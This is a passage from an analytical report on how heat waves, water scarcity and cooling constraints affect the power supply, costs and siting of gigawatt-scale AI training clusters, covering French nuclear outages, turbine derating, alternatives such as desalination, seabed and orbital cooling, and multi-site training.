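The July figure comes from Live in the Future's *France Built 57 Nuclear Reactors to Fight Climate Change* (2026). It also gives 8.8 GW for the month but doesn't match that figure to that day's count. Both July figures are below the August peak. The August 9 figure comes from AFP, as carried by Youboox.

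*Extreme weather and jellyfish knock one-fifth of France's nuclear capacity offline* (Blackburn and Duchêne, 2026) reports that EDF had eight reactors shut and five at reduced power on August 12. Much of the lost capacity was at Gravelines, on the Channel coast, where a swarm of jellyfish had clogged the seawater pumps. Argus Media put the reduction there at 3.63 GW. Subtracting that from the total leaves about 9.2 GW, close to the level three days earlier. The best estimate of the peak loss from heat and drought alone is therefore just under 10 GW, around August 9. Renewable Energy Industry gives "up to 7.3 gigawatts" for August 12, but that would be less than 12% of the fleet's capacity and can't be reconciled with AFP's figure of 20.4%.

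EDF's forecasts for the rest of August were no better, implying a maximum loss of 12,474 MW between August 14 and September 1, according to pv magazine (2026).

### Why the lights stayed on

EDF lost 1 TWh of output to climate limits in June, when it generated 33 TWh, and about 2 TWh in July. The June cuts began on the 22nd and averaged about 4.6 GW for the rest of the month. July's cuts averaged 2.7 GW, less than half of that month's peak, because cooler nights and weeks gave the rivers time to recover.

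Heat raised French demand, but it stayed below 60 GW, compared with historical winter peaks of around 90 GW. Solar panels supplied about 20 GW in the middle of the day. EDF says France still had an average of 10 GW available for export during the heat. A one-gigawatt cluster with a peak PUE of 1.4 would have cut that to 8.6 GW. On these numbers, France could have run several frontier clusters through the July heat, though its neighbors would have had less to import.

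Power supply was tighter in the evenings than on average over the day. Solar output falls before people turn off their air conditioning, and winds are often weak across Europe during a heat wave. Lempriere cites a study that found wind output 30 to 50% lower during heat waves in Europe, northern Asia and Australia. On June 24, Britain's grid operator paid as much as £1,400 per megawatt-hour for imports. An analyst should therefore check the margin between supply and demand at about 8 p.m. on the hottest weekday, both at home and in neighboring countries, because the same weather affects their rivers and wind farms.

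### Annual losses and later decades

By mid-August, heat and drought had reduced French nuclear output by nearly 5 TWh, according to Argus Media. That is an average loss of roughly 4 GW over about seven weeks, but only about 1.3% of a year's output. Kpler's *Can strong French nuclear fleet utilisation absorb outage headwinds?* (2026) still forecast 369 to 372 TWh for 2026, close to the top of EDF's target range of 350 to 370 TWh. Boursorama's *Nucléaire : le parc français bat son record de puissance indisponible* (2026) reports the largest loss of capacity to heat and drought yet recorded, but also quotes EDF as calling the effect on nuclear output "very small." Both descriptions are accurate because EDF was referring to energy, while the record is for capacity on a particular day.

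A developer running a cluster cares more about how much power is lost on a given day than over the whole year. Losing 1.3% of annual output within seven weeks takes away about 9% of what the fleet normally has available in summer, and more than twice that at the peak. The same loss spread evenly over the year would be negligible.

Tadrous and coauthors found that heat waves reduced annual nuclear generation by 0.6% on average between 2003 and 2022. The worst national loss in that period was France's 1.3% in 2003, or 5.5 TWh. They note that France lost only 0.5 TWh in 2022, another severe summer, and credit better cooling systems and maintenance planning. The comparison probably overstates the improvement, because corrosion had already taken many French reactors offline in 2022, leaving less output for the heat to cut. In 2026, with most of the fleet back in service, the loss was about ten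 times as large as in 2022. Thibault Laconde, a French specialist in climate risks to energy, calls 2026 unprecedented for such outages in the title of a December review in *Indisponibilités climatiques* (Laconde 2026).

Losses will probably grow. France's Court of Auditors warned in 2023 that climate-related reactor outages could become three to four times as frequent by 2050. If lost energy rose in proportion, the average loss would increase from 0.6% to about 2%. That would hardly weaken the case for building a cluster in France, but losses in a bad summer could be several times those in an average one, and air conditioning will have raised summer demand by then.

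The forecast also depends on what EDF builds. According to DW, the company plans to spend €8.7 billion over 15 years on climate adaptation, and four of the first six new reactors will be on the coast. The other two will be at Bugey, with cooling towers. Reactors cooled by seawater don't depend on river flow, but they can have other problems, as Gravelines shows.

### A gigawatt cluster on its own gas turbines

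In hot weather, a cluster with no grid connection needs more power for cooling while its turbines produce less. Suppose its computers draw 1,000 MW and its owner has installed turbines rated at 1,400 MW, enough for a peak PUE of 1.4. On a 40°C afternoon, the air is 25 degrees above the turbines' rating temperature. At 0.7% per degree, they lose 17.5% of their output and deliver 1,155 MW. The site needs 1,400 MW, so it is 245 MW short.

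The example assumes that every computer is running at full load, every turbine is working, and nothing cools the air entering the turbines. It also assumes air-cooled chillers at their least efficient, which is why the PUE is as high as 1.4. Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter.

| Design | Supply at 40°C | Need at full load | IT power it can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chillers, turbines losing 0.7% per degree | 1,155 MW | 1,400 MW | 825 MW |
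| Chillers, turbines losing 1% per degree | 1,050 MW | 1,400 MW | 750 MW |
| Chillers, turbine air cooled to 26°C by evaporation | 1,292 MW | 1,400 MW | 923 MW |
| Cooling towers in place of chillers | 1,155 MW | 1,090 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Dry coolers only, with chips that accept 45°C | 1,155 MW | 1,120 MW | 1,000 MW |

The last two designs have no shortage because they avoid running chillers. The cluster's load matters as much as its cooling design. Clusters draw 60 to 80% of their capacity on average, and at 80% the site in the first row would need only 1,120 MW and could run normally. The shortage arises when a training run uses the whole cluster on a very hot afternoon.

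An owner who wants full power at 40°C can install more turbines. If turbines produce 82.5% of their rated output at that temperature, supplying 1,400 MW requires about 1,700 MW of rated capacity, 300 MW more than in the example, plus spares for breakdowns. A developer who sizes the plant from the manufacturer's rating, or from the local average temperature, will be short of power in the first hot summer. This error is easy to avoid at the design stage, but extra turbines ordered afterwards may take years to arrive.

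Even if the owner does nothing, a shortfall of this size for 200 hours a year would reduce the site's annual computing by only 0.4%. By the definitions used so far, heat adds cost here but does not stop the project.

### What operators can do in the worst hours

Slowing the chips is usually better than switching some off. Computers in a large training run work in step, so removing a sixth of them would require reorganizing the job, while reducing power to all of them only slows it down. Chips are also more efficient at lower speeds because they can run at a lower voltage. In theory, a chip's power can fall with the cube of its clock speed.

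To fit within 1,155 MW, the example site has to cut its IT power by 175 MW. AI chips use roughly 570 MW of the site's 1,000 MW of IT power, so their power would have to fall by about 30% if the other hardware kept drawing the same amount. Under the cube rule, the chips would run only 11% slower, whereas switching machines off would lose 17.5% of the computing. Slowing real chips saves less power than the rule predicts because their memory and idle circuits keep drawing power, so the actual loss is probably between these two figures.

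A cruder option is for the operator to save the model's state to storage, pause the run, and resume it in the evening. This can free most of the site's power, far more than the example needs. A gigawatt site that stops abruptly may also destabilize the turbines or the grid.

A 2025 field trial in Phoenix provides some evidence that flexible computing works. The startup Emerald AI cut the power use of a 256-chip cluster by 25% for three hours during peak grid demand, while keeping the jobs within agreed performance limits. That is more than the 17.5% cut the example site needs, but the site might have to sustain its cut for six hours, across thousands of times as many chips, during a single training run. The trial used a mixture of jobs, some of which could wait. It shows that software can control the load in this way, but provides less evidence about what a frontier developer would lose.

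**Batteries** suit a short evening peak better than a long hot day. Covering 245 MW for six hours takes 1,470 megawatt-hours of storage, which the site must then recharge overnight. At 20°C the turbines in the example deliver 1,351 MW. If the site's PUE falls to 1.25 at night, that leaves about 100 MW for charging, or 1,000 megawatt-hours over ten hours before charging losses, so the batteries would start the second hot day partly empty. Batteries help more at a site with a grid connection, where surplus solar power can charge them at noon. Heat affects batteries too, because their cooling systems draw power. Lempriere reports that temperatures above 40°C reduced the output and running time of storage plants during a severe heat wave in Australia in early 2026.

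Most data centers already have backup generators, though not always with enough capacity for the whole load. Generators burn about 0.27 liters of diesel per kilowatt-hour, so supplying 245 MW for six hours a day would take roughly 400,000 liters, or 13 tanker loads, each day. Diesel can power a site through an emergency if fuel deliveries continue, but air-quality permits often limit how many hours the generators can run.

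Operators can get more power from gas turbines with relatively little water by using it to cool the intake air. A gas turbine draws in about 2.5 kilograms of air per second for each megawatt, so 1,400 MW of turbines take in about 3,500 kilograms per second. When the air is dry and 40°C, wet pads can cool it to 26°C by evaporating about 20 liters of water per second. This adds about 137 MW of output and uses roughly half a liter of water per extra kilowatt-hour.

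Using the same water to replace chillers saves much less electricity. Evaporating 1.5 liters removes one kilowatt-hour of heat and, on an afternoon this hot, saves about 0.3 kilowatt-hours of electricity, so each kilowatt-hour saved takes about 5 liters. An operator with limited water should therefore cool the turbines' air first, which would take about 430,000 liters over six hours. Covering the remaining 108 MW by replacing some chilling with evaporation would take another 3.2 million liters, for a daily total of about a million gallons.

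That is a ninth of what full evaporative cooling would use in a day, and a site might need it only a few dozen times a year. But the demand comes on peak days, so the local water system has to be able to supply it during a heat wave. At 35°C and 60% humidity, the pads would cool the turbines' intake air by only about 5 degrees and add about 50 MW.

A cluster on the grid may also slow down when power costs more than the computing is worth. At £1,400 per megawatt-hour, a site drawing 1,400 MW would pay almost £2 million an hour. The cluster's capital cost of about $38 billion, spread over five years, is roughly $0.9 million an hour. The owner has already spent that money, so the decision depends on what an hour of training is worth. A company racing to finish a model might pay the higher price, but most others would stop until the evening peak passes.

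## Pricing the alternatives where water or cool air is short

A developer who can't get enough cooling water can usually pay for an alternative. Most alternatives cost little compared with the chips they would keep running, but some take longer to build than the cluster itself.

### The benchmark

Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion, of which $12 billion pays for the building, land and utility works and the rest for servers and networks. The cost is about $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, because part of that power goes to cooling and losses. Epoch AI applies the same cost per watt to every site, whatever its chips or local wages, so the $38 billion figure, one percent of which is $380 million, is useful for judging scale but not for budgeting a site.

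The benchmark also gives a rough cost of delay. Spread over five years, $38 billion is about $21 million a day, so an alternative that adds 1% to the cost pays for itself if it brings the cluster into service 18 days sooner. This estimate assumes the owner has already bought the chips and can't use them elsewhere. A developer that postpones the purchase loses less money but still falls behind its rivals.

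The examples below assume a cluster with 1 GW of IT power. If its cooling towers run at four cycles of concentration, it takes in 48,000 cubic meters (12.7 million gallons) of water a day at full load in hot weather.

### Dry cooling with extra generation

Dry cooling uses electricity instead of water, so its cost depends mostly on the extra power. At 40°C, gas turbines deliver about 82.5% of their rated output. A site that generates its own power therefore needs turbines rated at about 1,320 MW with cooling towers and 1,700 MW with air-cooled chillers. At an assumed $2,000 per kilowatt, the additional 380 MW costs $760 million. The chillers add about $230 million, for a total of roughly $1 billion, or 2.6% of the benchmark. If the chips accept liquid at 45°C and dry coolers are enough without chillers, the site needs only about 36 MW of extra generation, which costs about $70 million.

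Availability is a bigger obstacle than price for turbines. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), from the research nonprofit Forethought, reports multi-year backlogs at turbine manufacturers and waits of up to five years for grid connections in many US regions. It also puts the five-year cost of a gigawatt of computing at $37.6 billion on the grid, $36.8 billion with on-site solar and gas, and $42.5 billion with solar and enough batteries to do without gas. These totals include energy and staff but only a quarter of the building's cost, because the building lasts 20 years. They are close to Epoch AI's $38 billion only by coincidence.

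Solar and batteries cost $4.9 billion more than the grid. At $21 million a day, the extra cost pays off if it saves about eight months of waiting. On-site gas can save even more time. xAI used it in Memphis and had its first site running in 122 days.

Water is worth more where the power supply is fixed. With a 1,000 MW grid connection, cooling towers leave about 150 MW more for computers on a hot afternoon than chillers do, and a 150 MW cluster costs $5.7 billion. The water is worth less than that, because the operator could install those computers without it and slow them down in hot weather. The comparison still helps explain why some developers spend hundreds of millions of dollars on pipes.

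### Paying for public water works

Amazon (2026) plans to spend up to $400 million on public water infrastructure for three campuses in northwest Louisiana, about 2% of its planned $18 billion investment there. The campuses will use water only when the air is warmer than about 85°F (29°C). According to Louisiana Economic Development's *Amazon Grows Northwest Louisiana Planned Investment to $18 Billion*, that will be less than 13% of the year, or fewer than 1,140 hours.

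The water works may not be cheaper than the electricity they save. If the $18 billion includes servers, it pays for about 470 MW of computers at the benchmark, and chillers and the generating capacity to run them would cost roughly $300 million. If it covers only buildings and utility works, the campuses could hold 1,500 MW of computers, and the chillers and generating capacity would cost more than $900 million. Amazon's $400 million falls between these two estimates. A company in this position may care more about needing a smaller power connection than about the difference in price.

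Capacity can cost much more per gallon in a small town. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* describes a developer in Wisconsin that asked for 1.2 MGD from a town with less than 2 MGD to spare. The request led to upgrades that cost the developer over $100 million, or more than $83 per gallon of daily capacity requested. The water was for cooling according to early reports, but for fire suppression according to later ones. If the later reports are right, even a site that evaporates no water may have to pay for a large pipe.

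The Indiana project that will supply Meta's campus costs about $31 per gallon of daily capacity. This includes $560 million for new supply and $225 million for upgrades to existing works, but not the $350 million for wastewater treatment.

Han and colleagues value the new water capacity that US data centers will need by 2030 at $7–28 billion if computing grows slowly and $15–58 billion if it grows fast. These figures assume that sites keep using water at the 2024 rate. In their optimistic scenario, the ranges fall to $2–9 billion and $6–24 billion. The first pair of ranges works out to $10 to $40 for each gallon per day of capacity. At those prices, the gigawatt cluster's 12.7 MGD would cost $130 million to $510 million, or 0.3% to 1.3% of the benchmark. At the Wisconsin price, it would cost $1.1 billion, or 2.8%.

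Utilities have far less money than developers. US water and wastewater systems, nearly all of them small or medium-sized, already need $1.3 trillion to $3.4 trillion of investment over the next 20 years. State laws often require large new users to pay their share of an expansion, which shifts the cost to developers, who can afford it. But developers can't shorten the schedule much by spending more. The Indiana works take six years, and finding and developing a new source can take 20.

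### Treated wastewater

Cooling towers can use wastewater instead of drinking water, and a city produces wastewater even in a drought. If each person produces roughly 60 gallons a day, a gigawatt cluster would need the sewage of about 210,000 people, so a small town can't supply one. Evaporating the water can also leave less for users downstream if the city used to return it to a river.

In Memphis, xAI promised to build a plant that would clean municipal wastewater for its first data center, Colossus, and for other industrial users nearby. The plant was meant to reduce demand on the aquifer that supplies the city's drinking water. Wastewater Digest (2026) gives its capacity as up to 13 million gallons per day (MGD), almost exactly what a gigawatt of evaporative cooling takes in.

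The company broke ground in October 2025 and planned to finish in the fall of 2026, but it stopped work in April. Wittenberg and Willson (2026), in *XAI sidelines major water reuse project as IPO looms*, report that xAI had hoped to build the plant for $80 million, although the local utility had estimated $200 million in their first conversation. Elon Musk said the company would finish Colossus 2 first. At the benchmark, Colossus 2 costs about $47 billion, so even the higher estimate for the plant is 0.4% of that.

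City officials have confirmed that construction will resume in January 2027, according to The Daily Memphian's *After delays, officials confirm construction of SpaceXSI’s wastewater-treatment plant will resume*. The plant needs a new design team because the original engineers have left the project. About half a year remained on the schedule when work stopped, so the plant is unlikely to open before mid-2027.

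xAI has been able to wait because it can buy drinking water. It has requested up to 3.7 MGD for its first two Memphis sites. The city can't make the company build the plant, because xAI never took on a legal duty to do so, and the city's right to buy back the land ended once construction began. In a town with no drinking water to spare, the same pause would have left an evaporative site without cooling.

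### Desalination

Most modern desalination plants push seawater through membranes that hold back the salt, which takes about 3 to 4 kilowatt-hours per cubic meter. Supplying 48,000 cubic meters a day therefore takes

48,000 × 3.5 ÷ 24 = 7,000 kW,

or 7 MW, 0.7% of the cluster's IT power. Cooling towers save around 200 MW compared with chillers, so desalinating the water uses only 3.5% of the electricity that the water saves. The water is also low in minerals, which lets the tower run more cycles. At ten cycles, the cluster needs 40,000 cubic meters a day instead of 48,000.

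The plant itself is affordable too. The Carlsbad plant near San Diego cost about $1 billion and produces 50 MGD. At the same unit price, a 12.7 MGD plant would cost about $250 million, or 0.7% of the benchmark.

Moving the water inland can cost more than desalinating it. Suppose the cluster is 200 kilometers from the coast and 300 meters above sea level, and pipe friction adds the equivalent of another 400 meters of lift. Pumping then takes about 2.4 kilowatt-hours per cubic meter, or 5 MW in total, which is still very little. But at an assumed $2.5 million per kilometer, the pipeline costs $500 million. Together, the plant and pipeline cost 2% of the benchmark.

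Brine is a bigger problem than electricity. A plant that turns 45% of its seawater into fresh water produces about 59,000 cubic meters of brine a day, nearly twice as salty as the sea, and regulators have to approve where it goes. An inland plant can use salty groundwater, which takes less energy to treat, but it has no ocean to discharge into. If it recovers 80% of the water, it has to dispose of 12,000 cubic meters of brine a day. Evaporating that much in a desert where ponds lose 5 millimeters a day would take 2.4 square kilometers of ponds.

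Permits can take longer than construction. The developer of the Carlsbad desalination plant began planning in 1998, started building in 2012 and opened the plant in 2015. A data center developer who needs water within two years could buy it from an existing plant with spare capacity, but probably couldn't rely on a new one.

### Storing cold water

An operator short of power only on hot afternoons can chill water at night, store it in insulated tanks, and turn the chillers down the next day. A cubic meter of water that warms by 10°C absorbs 11.6 kilowatt-hours of heat.

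The off-grid site in the earlier example was 245 MW short at 40°C. To close that gap for six hours, stored water would have to replace about four fifths of the chilling. This would take 410,000 cubic meters of water, about 165 Olympic swimming pools. At an assumed $300 per cubic meter, the tanks would cost about $120 million. The site may also need another $90 million of chillers to refill them overnight while the computers keep running. Together, the tanks and chillers would cost about 0.6% of the benchmark.

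Recooling the tanks over 12 hours takes about 90 MW, and the example site has about 100 MW to spare at night. A breakdown or an unusually warm night could use up that margin, so the tanks would start the next day partly warm. Filling them for the first time also takes more water than a cooling tower takes in over eight days. The operator can spread that over a wet winter, and afterwards the tanks lose very little water.

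*Small Bottle, Big Pipe* proposes a different kind of "water battery": a site with both evaporative and dry cooling. The operator evaporates water when the grid is short of power and runs the dry system when the town is short of water. The operator has to pay for both systems, and the arrangement fails if a heat wave strains the grid and the water system on the same afternoon.

### Seawater and the seabed

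A coastal cluster can use seawater for once-through cooling. Removing a gigawatt of heat requires about 24 cubic meters of seawater per second, and lifting that water 15 meters takes only about 4 MW. Even if the intake, pumps and corrosion-resistant heat exchangers cost $500 million, they would add 1.3% to the benchmark. The developer needs a coastal site and a permit to discharge warm water, and has to keep jellyfish out of the intake. A closed power station may already have a usable intake, which could save years.

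Putting computers on the seabed also removes the need for chillers and cooling towers, but makes repairs much harder. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) report that the existing projects are small.

Microsoft's Project Natick began in 2015 with a single rack off California, where cooling used 3% of the power. In 2018, the company sank a sealed steel cylinder with 864 servers off Orkney. Over two years, fewer than 1% of the servers failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. The cylinder was filled with dry nitrogen instead of air, and there were no people inside to disturb the equipment. Microsoft nevertheless ended the project in 2024, and many observers blamed the difficulty of servicing and upgrading sealed hardware. The cylinder drew 240 kW, so a gigawatt would take more than 4,000 of them.

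The Chinese company Highlander runs the only commercial underwater data centers. It installed its first commercial module off Hainan in 2023 and a second, with about 400 servers, in 2025. It hopes to have 100 modules there eventually. Its wind-powered site near Shanghai, which is partly above the water, opened in May 2026. That site was running at 2.3 MW, with 24 MW planned, which is only 2.4% of a gigawatt.

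Large training runs need frequent repairs. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have one every half hour. Technicians on land fix many of these problems by reseating or cleaning an optical connector. On the seabed, the operator would have to install large numbers of spare links and chips or haul up the whole module. Teague and colleagues conclude that only a well-funded state trying to hide the cluster would accept the cost and delay, though it might not stay hidden. Dry coolers on land need almost as little power as underwater cooling, so a company that just wants to save water has no reason to build on the seabed.

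### Orbit

A satellite has no air or water to carry heat away, so it has to radiate all of it as infrared light. The heat that a panel radiates from its two sides is

heat = 2 × emissivity × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × area × temperature⁴,

with heat in watts, area in square meters and temperature in kelvins. Emissivity measures how well a surface radiates, from 0 to 1. A panel at 40°C (313 K) with an emissivity of 0.9 sheds about 980 watts per square meter, so a gigawatt takes about one square kilometer. Heat arriving from the Earth and the Sun would raise that somewhat. At 20°C, the area grows by 30%, which is why designers want the radiators to run warm.

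The solar panels would be larger than the square kilometer of radiator. Sunlight in orbit delivers about 1,360 watts per square meter, so at 22% efficiency, generating a gigawatt takes more than three square kilometers of panels.

The weight of the radiators matters more than their area. Those on the International Space Station shed about 13 watts per kilogram. Forethought estimates that warmer, carbon-fiber panels could shed about 175, so the panels needed to shed a gigawatt would weigh 5,700 tonnes. Nobody has flown such panels at this scale. If they work, thermal hardware would make up 2–5% of the total cost, less than data centers on Earth spend on cooling over a comparable period.

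Launch costs are the main obstacle to putting compute in orbit. Forethought puts the current price at about $1,500 per kilogram and estimates that the 145 Starship launches a year that US regulators currently allow could carry about half a gigawatt of computing. At 150 tonnes per launch, that implies a full gigawatt would weigh about 43,500 tonnes and cost about $65 billion to launch at today's price, excluding the chips.

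Forethought estimates that a gigawatt of compute in orbit would cost $48.2 billion over five years if launch costs $250 per kilogram, compared with $37.6 billion on the ground. The orbital total falls to $35 billion at $100 per kilogram and to $30.3 billion at $50. To reach $100, SpaceX would have to fly each Starship about ten times, and as of early 2026 it had not yet reused the upper stage.

These totals allow for failed chips that nobody can replace. Forethought assumes 9% fail each year, which leaves a satellite fleet with 62% of its computing power after five years. Connecting the satellites is still an unsolved problem, because today's laser links carry 1 to 100 gigabits per second, far too little for a large training run. The first orbital sites would probably run finished models for users instead.

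Very little computing hardware is in orbit so far. The startup Starcloud launched a satellite with one Nvidia H100 in November 2025, according to Data Center Frontier's *Starcloud Launches Orbital AI Data Center With NVIDIA H100 GPU*. Axiom Space launched its first two computing nodes in January 2026, according to its *Orbital Data Centers*. China's Three-Body constellation has 12 satellites in orbit and has run one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

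Google launched a refrigerator-sized satellite with four of its own AI chips on October 1, 2026. Later that month it received the first AI response from a data center chip of this type in orbit (Beals, 2026, *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*). The chips can reportedly run for about 15 minutes before they have to cool down (Maxwell, 2026, *Google Launches AI Data Center Prototype Into Orbit on SpaceX Rocket*). Google fitted them into a ready-made satellite, so the pauses are a limit of the prototype, and a larger radiator might allow continuous cooling. Google plans to launch two more satellites in 2027.

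SpaceX envisions a far larger system of a million satellites producing 120 GW, according to Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026). Each satellite would produce 120 kW, about enough for one rack of 72 Nvidia chips, so a gigawatt would take more than 8,000 of them. The first design has a 70-meter wingspan, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX's 230-foot-wide orbital AI data center satellite* (2026). SpaceX had launched none of the satellites by July 31, 2026, according to NewSpace Index's *Space Data Center Constellations* (2026). Forethought expects orbit to hold no meaningful share of the world's AI computing before 2030, but considers a large share credible later in the 2030s.

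### Whether money or time decides

On land, every alternative except solar with batteries costs less than about 3% of the benchmark. A developer recovers 3% by opening 55 days sooner, so price alone should rarely stop a frontier cluster. Price can still be an obstacle for a town that has to finance the works itself, or for a company with a smaller budget. The Memphis plant shows that a company may put off even a cheap alternative when no contract requires it.

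Time limits developers more often, mostly because they have to wait for power. A developer can use dry cooling instead of waiting for a six-year water project, so a water shortage adds delay only if the last 380 MW of generation takes longer to get than the first 1,320 MW. Long water projects therefore matter most where spare power is also scarce.

The table gives costs for 1 GW of IT power. The costs for dry cooling, desalination, storage and seawater are based on the assumed prices above, and the times for storage and seawater are rough guesses.

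| Alternative | Extra cost | Share of benchmark | Years needed | New dependency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chillers and extra gas turbines | About $1 billion | 2.6% | Up to several, because of turbine backlogs | Turbine makers and gas supply |
| Dry coolers alone, with chips that accept 45°C | About $70 million for generation | 0.2% | Little or no added time | Later chips accepting liquid as warm |
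| Public water works | $130 million to $1.1 billion | 0.3–2.8% | About 6 in Indiana, 20 or more for a new source | The utility and its source in a drought |
| Treated wastewater | $80–200 million | 0.2–0.5% | 1 planned in Memphis, nearly 2 or more in practice | A large city's sewage and treatment plant |
| Desalination | $250 million on the coast, $750 million inland | 0.7–2% | 3 to build, 17 in all at Carlsbad | Brine permits and a pipeline |
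| Stored chilled water | About $210 million | 0.6% | 1–2 | Spare power and cooler air at night |
| Seawater cooling on land | Perhaps $500 million | 1.3% | 2–5, less with an existing intake | A coastal site and a discharge permit |
| Seabed modules | Unknown at this scale | Unknown | Unknown, with 2.3 MW running at Shanghai | Special ships, and hardware that is hard to repair |
| Orbit | $65 billion for launch at today's price | 171% | At least 3–5 | Starship, and chips nobody can repair |

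## Judging whether these limits concentrate compute

Limits on water and cooling could either concentrate compute geographically or spread it out. If scarce water and cool air leave only a few good places to build, clusters will crowd together. If towns and utilities cap what each site can take, developers may have to split clusters across more places. And if the alternatives to water are expensive, the richest companies may end up owning most of the compute. Compute can spread across many places and still belong to a few companies.

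### Where the largest sites are

At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI was tracking 99 large AI data centers with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power, or 20.4 GW including cooling and other overheads. Five states host 37 of them. The power figures below are approximate because they are sums of Epoch AI's estimates for individual sites, some of which are projections for the autumn.

| State | Sites tracked | IT power now | Share of tracked power | Summer climate and water |
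|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 15 | 1.7 GW | 11% | Hot, dry in the west and humid near the coast |
| Ohio | 7 | 1.8 GW | 11% | Warm and humid, with plenty of water |
| Virginia | 7 | 1.0 GW | 7% | Hot and humid, usually wet |
| Nebraska | 4 | 0.7 GW | 4% | Hot summers, with large rivers and a large aquifer |
| Iowa | 4 | 0.4–0.9 GW | 3–6% | Hot, humid summers, usually wet |

Iowa's total depends on whether a 448 MW site in Cedar Rapids opened in November as planned.

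Ohio has half as many sites as Texas but about as much power. Tennessee has about 1.7 GW, nearly all of it at SpaceX's two sites in Memphis. The five largest sites account for 28% of the tracked power, and Colossus 2 alone for 8%.

The record for computing capacity at one site is also growing fast. According to Epoch AI, it doubles every seven months, or grows 3.3-fold a year, while the record for power grows 2.3-fold. Computing grows faster mostly because newer chips do more per watt. An owner whose site can't get more power can still raise its computing capacity by replacing chips, but the site will fall behind the leaders.

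Epoch AI's list is better for comparing states than for comparing countries or years. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (Epoch AI, 2025) reports that the list covered 13 US sites with about 15% of the world's AI compute in November 2025. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44%, so much of its growth comes from wider coverage. Most tracked sites are American, although Epoch AI uses a lower size threshold abroad to balance this.

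### Whether the map follows water and cool air

Cruzes, a network engineer, argues in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) that carbon intensity and water use are becoming "hard limits on where and how AI can be deployed." Cruzes adds that training is especially hard to relocate because thousands of chips have to work in step. But the argument is qualitative, with no estimate of how many places each limit rules out.

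Frontier clusters haven't gathered in cool, wet places, as they would if water and cool air decided where they go. Texas has the most sites and is hot nearly everywhere. The 473 MW Nusajaya site in Malaysia is close to the equator, where the air is too humid for evaporation to help much with cooling. CoreWeave's site in Norway, where the air is cold and water is plentiful, has only 42 MW. The largest planned campuses are in equally varied climates. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) projects 2,263 MW for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, 1,750 MW for Stargate's site in the New Mexico desert, and 1,632 MW for Meta's Hyperion in humid Louisiana.

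Power and land explain the American pattern better. Industrial customers pay roughly 6 to 9 cents per kilowatt-hour in the five states, compared with around 20 cents in California. California ranks third in Pew Research Center's *Virginia, Texas and Georgia lead the country in planned data centers*, which counts data centers of every kind, but it isn't among Epoch AI's top five. Older data centers often had to be near their users, but training doesn't, so developers can look for cheap power and large plots. Taxes probably explain less of the difference between states, because most states, including all five, have exempted data center equipment from sales tax.

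Virginia has more water than Texas. It also has 24% of all US data center capacity, compared with 15% in Texas, but Texas leads in new construction, according to TechRepublic's *Why Texas is Dominating as a Site for AI Factories*. A new data center may wait up to seven years for a grid connection in Northern Virginia, compared with one to three years in the United States generally. This suggests that grid access matters more than water, but Texas also has cheaper land and lighter regulation, and comparing two states can't separate the effects of these factors.

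### What a hot climate costs in Carnegie's model

A financial model can put a price on each factor separately. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, built one for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. It values a 100 MW AI data center in the United States at about $10 billion, counting its value over 12 years and what the business would be worth afterwards. They then changed one factor at a time.

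| Change | Loss of value | Share of $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million | 5.4% |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million | 4.4% |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million | 3.4% |
| Three-month delay | $178 million | 1.8% |
| Hot climate instead of a cool one like Finland's | $60 million | 0.6% |

Climate enters the model only through PUE, and a hot climate costs about as much as one month of delay. Phillips-Robins and colleagues don't list water among the inputs. Water could still add to costs by causing delays, since a three-month dispute over a water permit would cost about three times as much as a hot climate.

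The model's ranking of ten countries follows building speed more than weather. The United Arab Emirates comes first, with projects taking about 22 months from approval to first operation, and Germany comes last at 42. This baseline leaves out the effects of the recent war between the United States and Iran.

The $60 million is probably too low for a site that can't get more power. In the same model, that is the cost of a 14% rise in the electricity price, which is roughly equivalent to raising the PUE from 1.10 to 1.25. But if the utility caps the whole site's power, the higher PUE leaves enough power for 12% fewer computers. If value falls in proportion, the loss is up to $1.2 billion, which is more than the cost of a two-year delay. An operator that installs the extra computers anyway and slows them down on hot afternoons would lose much less. Climate therefore deserves little weight where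 power is plentiful, and more where a grid connection is the main constraint.

### Whether local caps split clusters up

A cap on one site matters less if a developer can train a model across several. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls multi-site training distributed when one organization controls all the sites, and decentralised when many owners pool their compute. Decentralised training over the internet is growing about twentyfold a year, but Epoch AI thinks it unlikely to reach frontier levels of compute this decade. Distributed training is therefore the more realistic way around a local cap.

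In the simplest form of training across several sites, each site holds a copy of the model, processes part of each batch of training data and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The sites combine their results before starting the next batch, so the links between them have to carry about one model's worth of data every few seconds.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* works through a 10 GW example. A 4,800-kilometer fiber network connects sites next to 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. The model has 72 trillion parameters of 16 bits each, so each exchange moves 1.15 petabits. This takes 0.19 seconds at 6 petabits per second, plus 0.024 seconds for the signal to travel. A batch takes nearly 5 seconds to process, so the exchanges lengthen training by less than 5%. The network costs $410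 million, under 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

A smaller split needs much less. Suppose a local cap forces a developer training a 2-trillion-parameter model to divide a 1 GW cluster between two sites 1,000 kilometers apart. Each exchange between the sites moves 32 terabits, so finishing it in a quarter of a second takes about 130 terabits per second, which three pairs of fibers can carry. At Epoch AI's price of $53,000 per kilometer, laying the cable costs $53 million, or 0.14% of the $38 billion benchmark. That is less than most alternatives to cooling water cost. The developer would still need permits along the whole route, and getting them could take longer than laying the cable.

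Other methods reduce the traffic. In DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, each site trains alone for a fixed number of steps and then shares only how far its parameters have moved:

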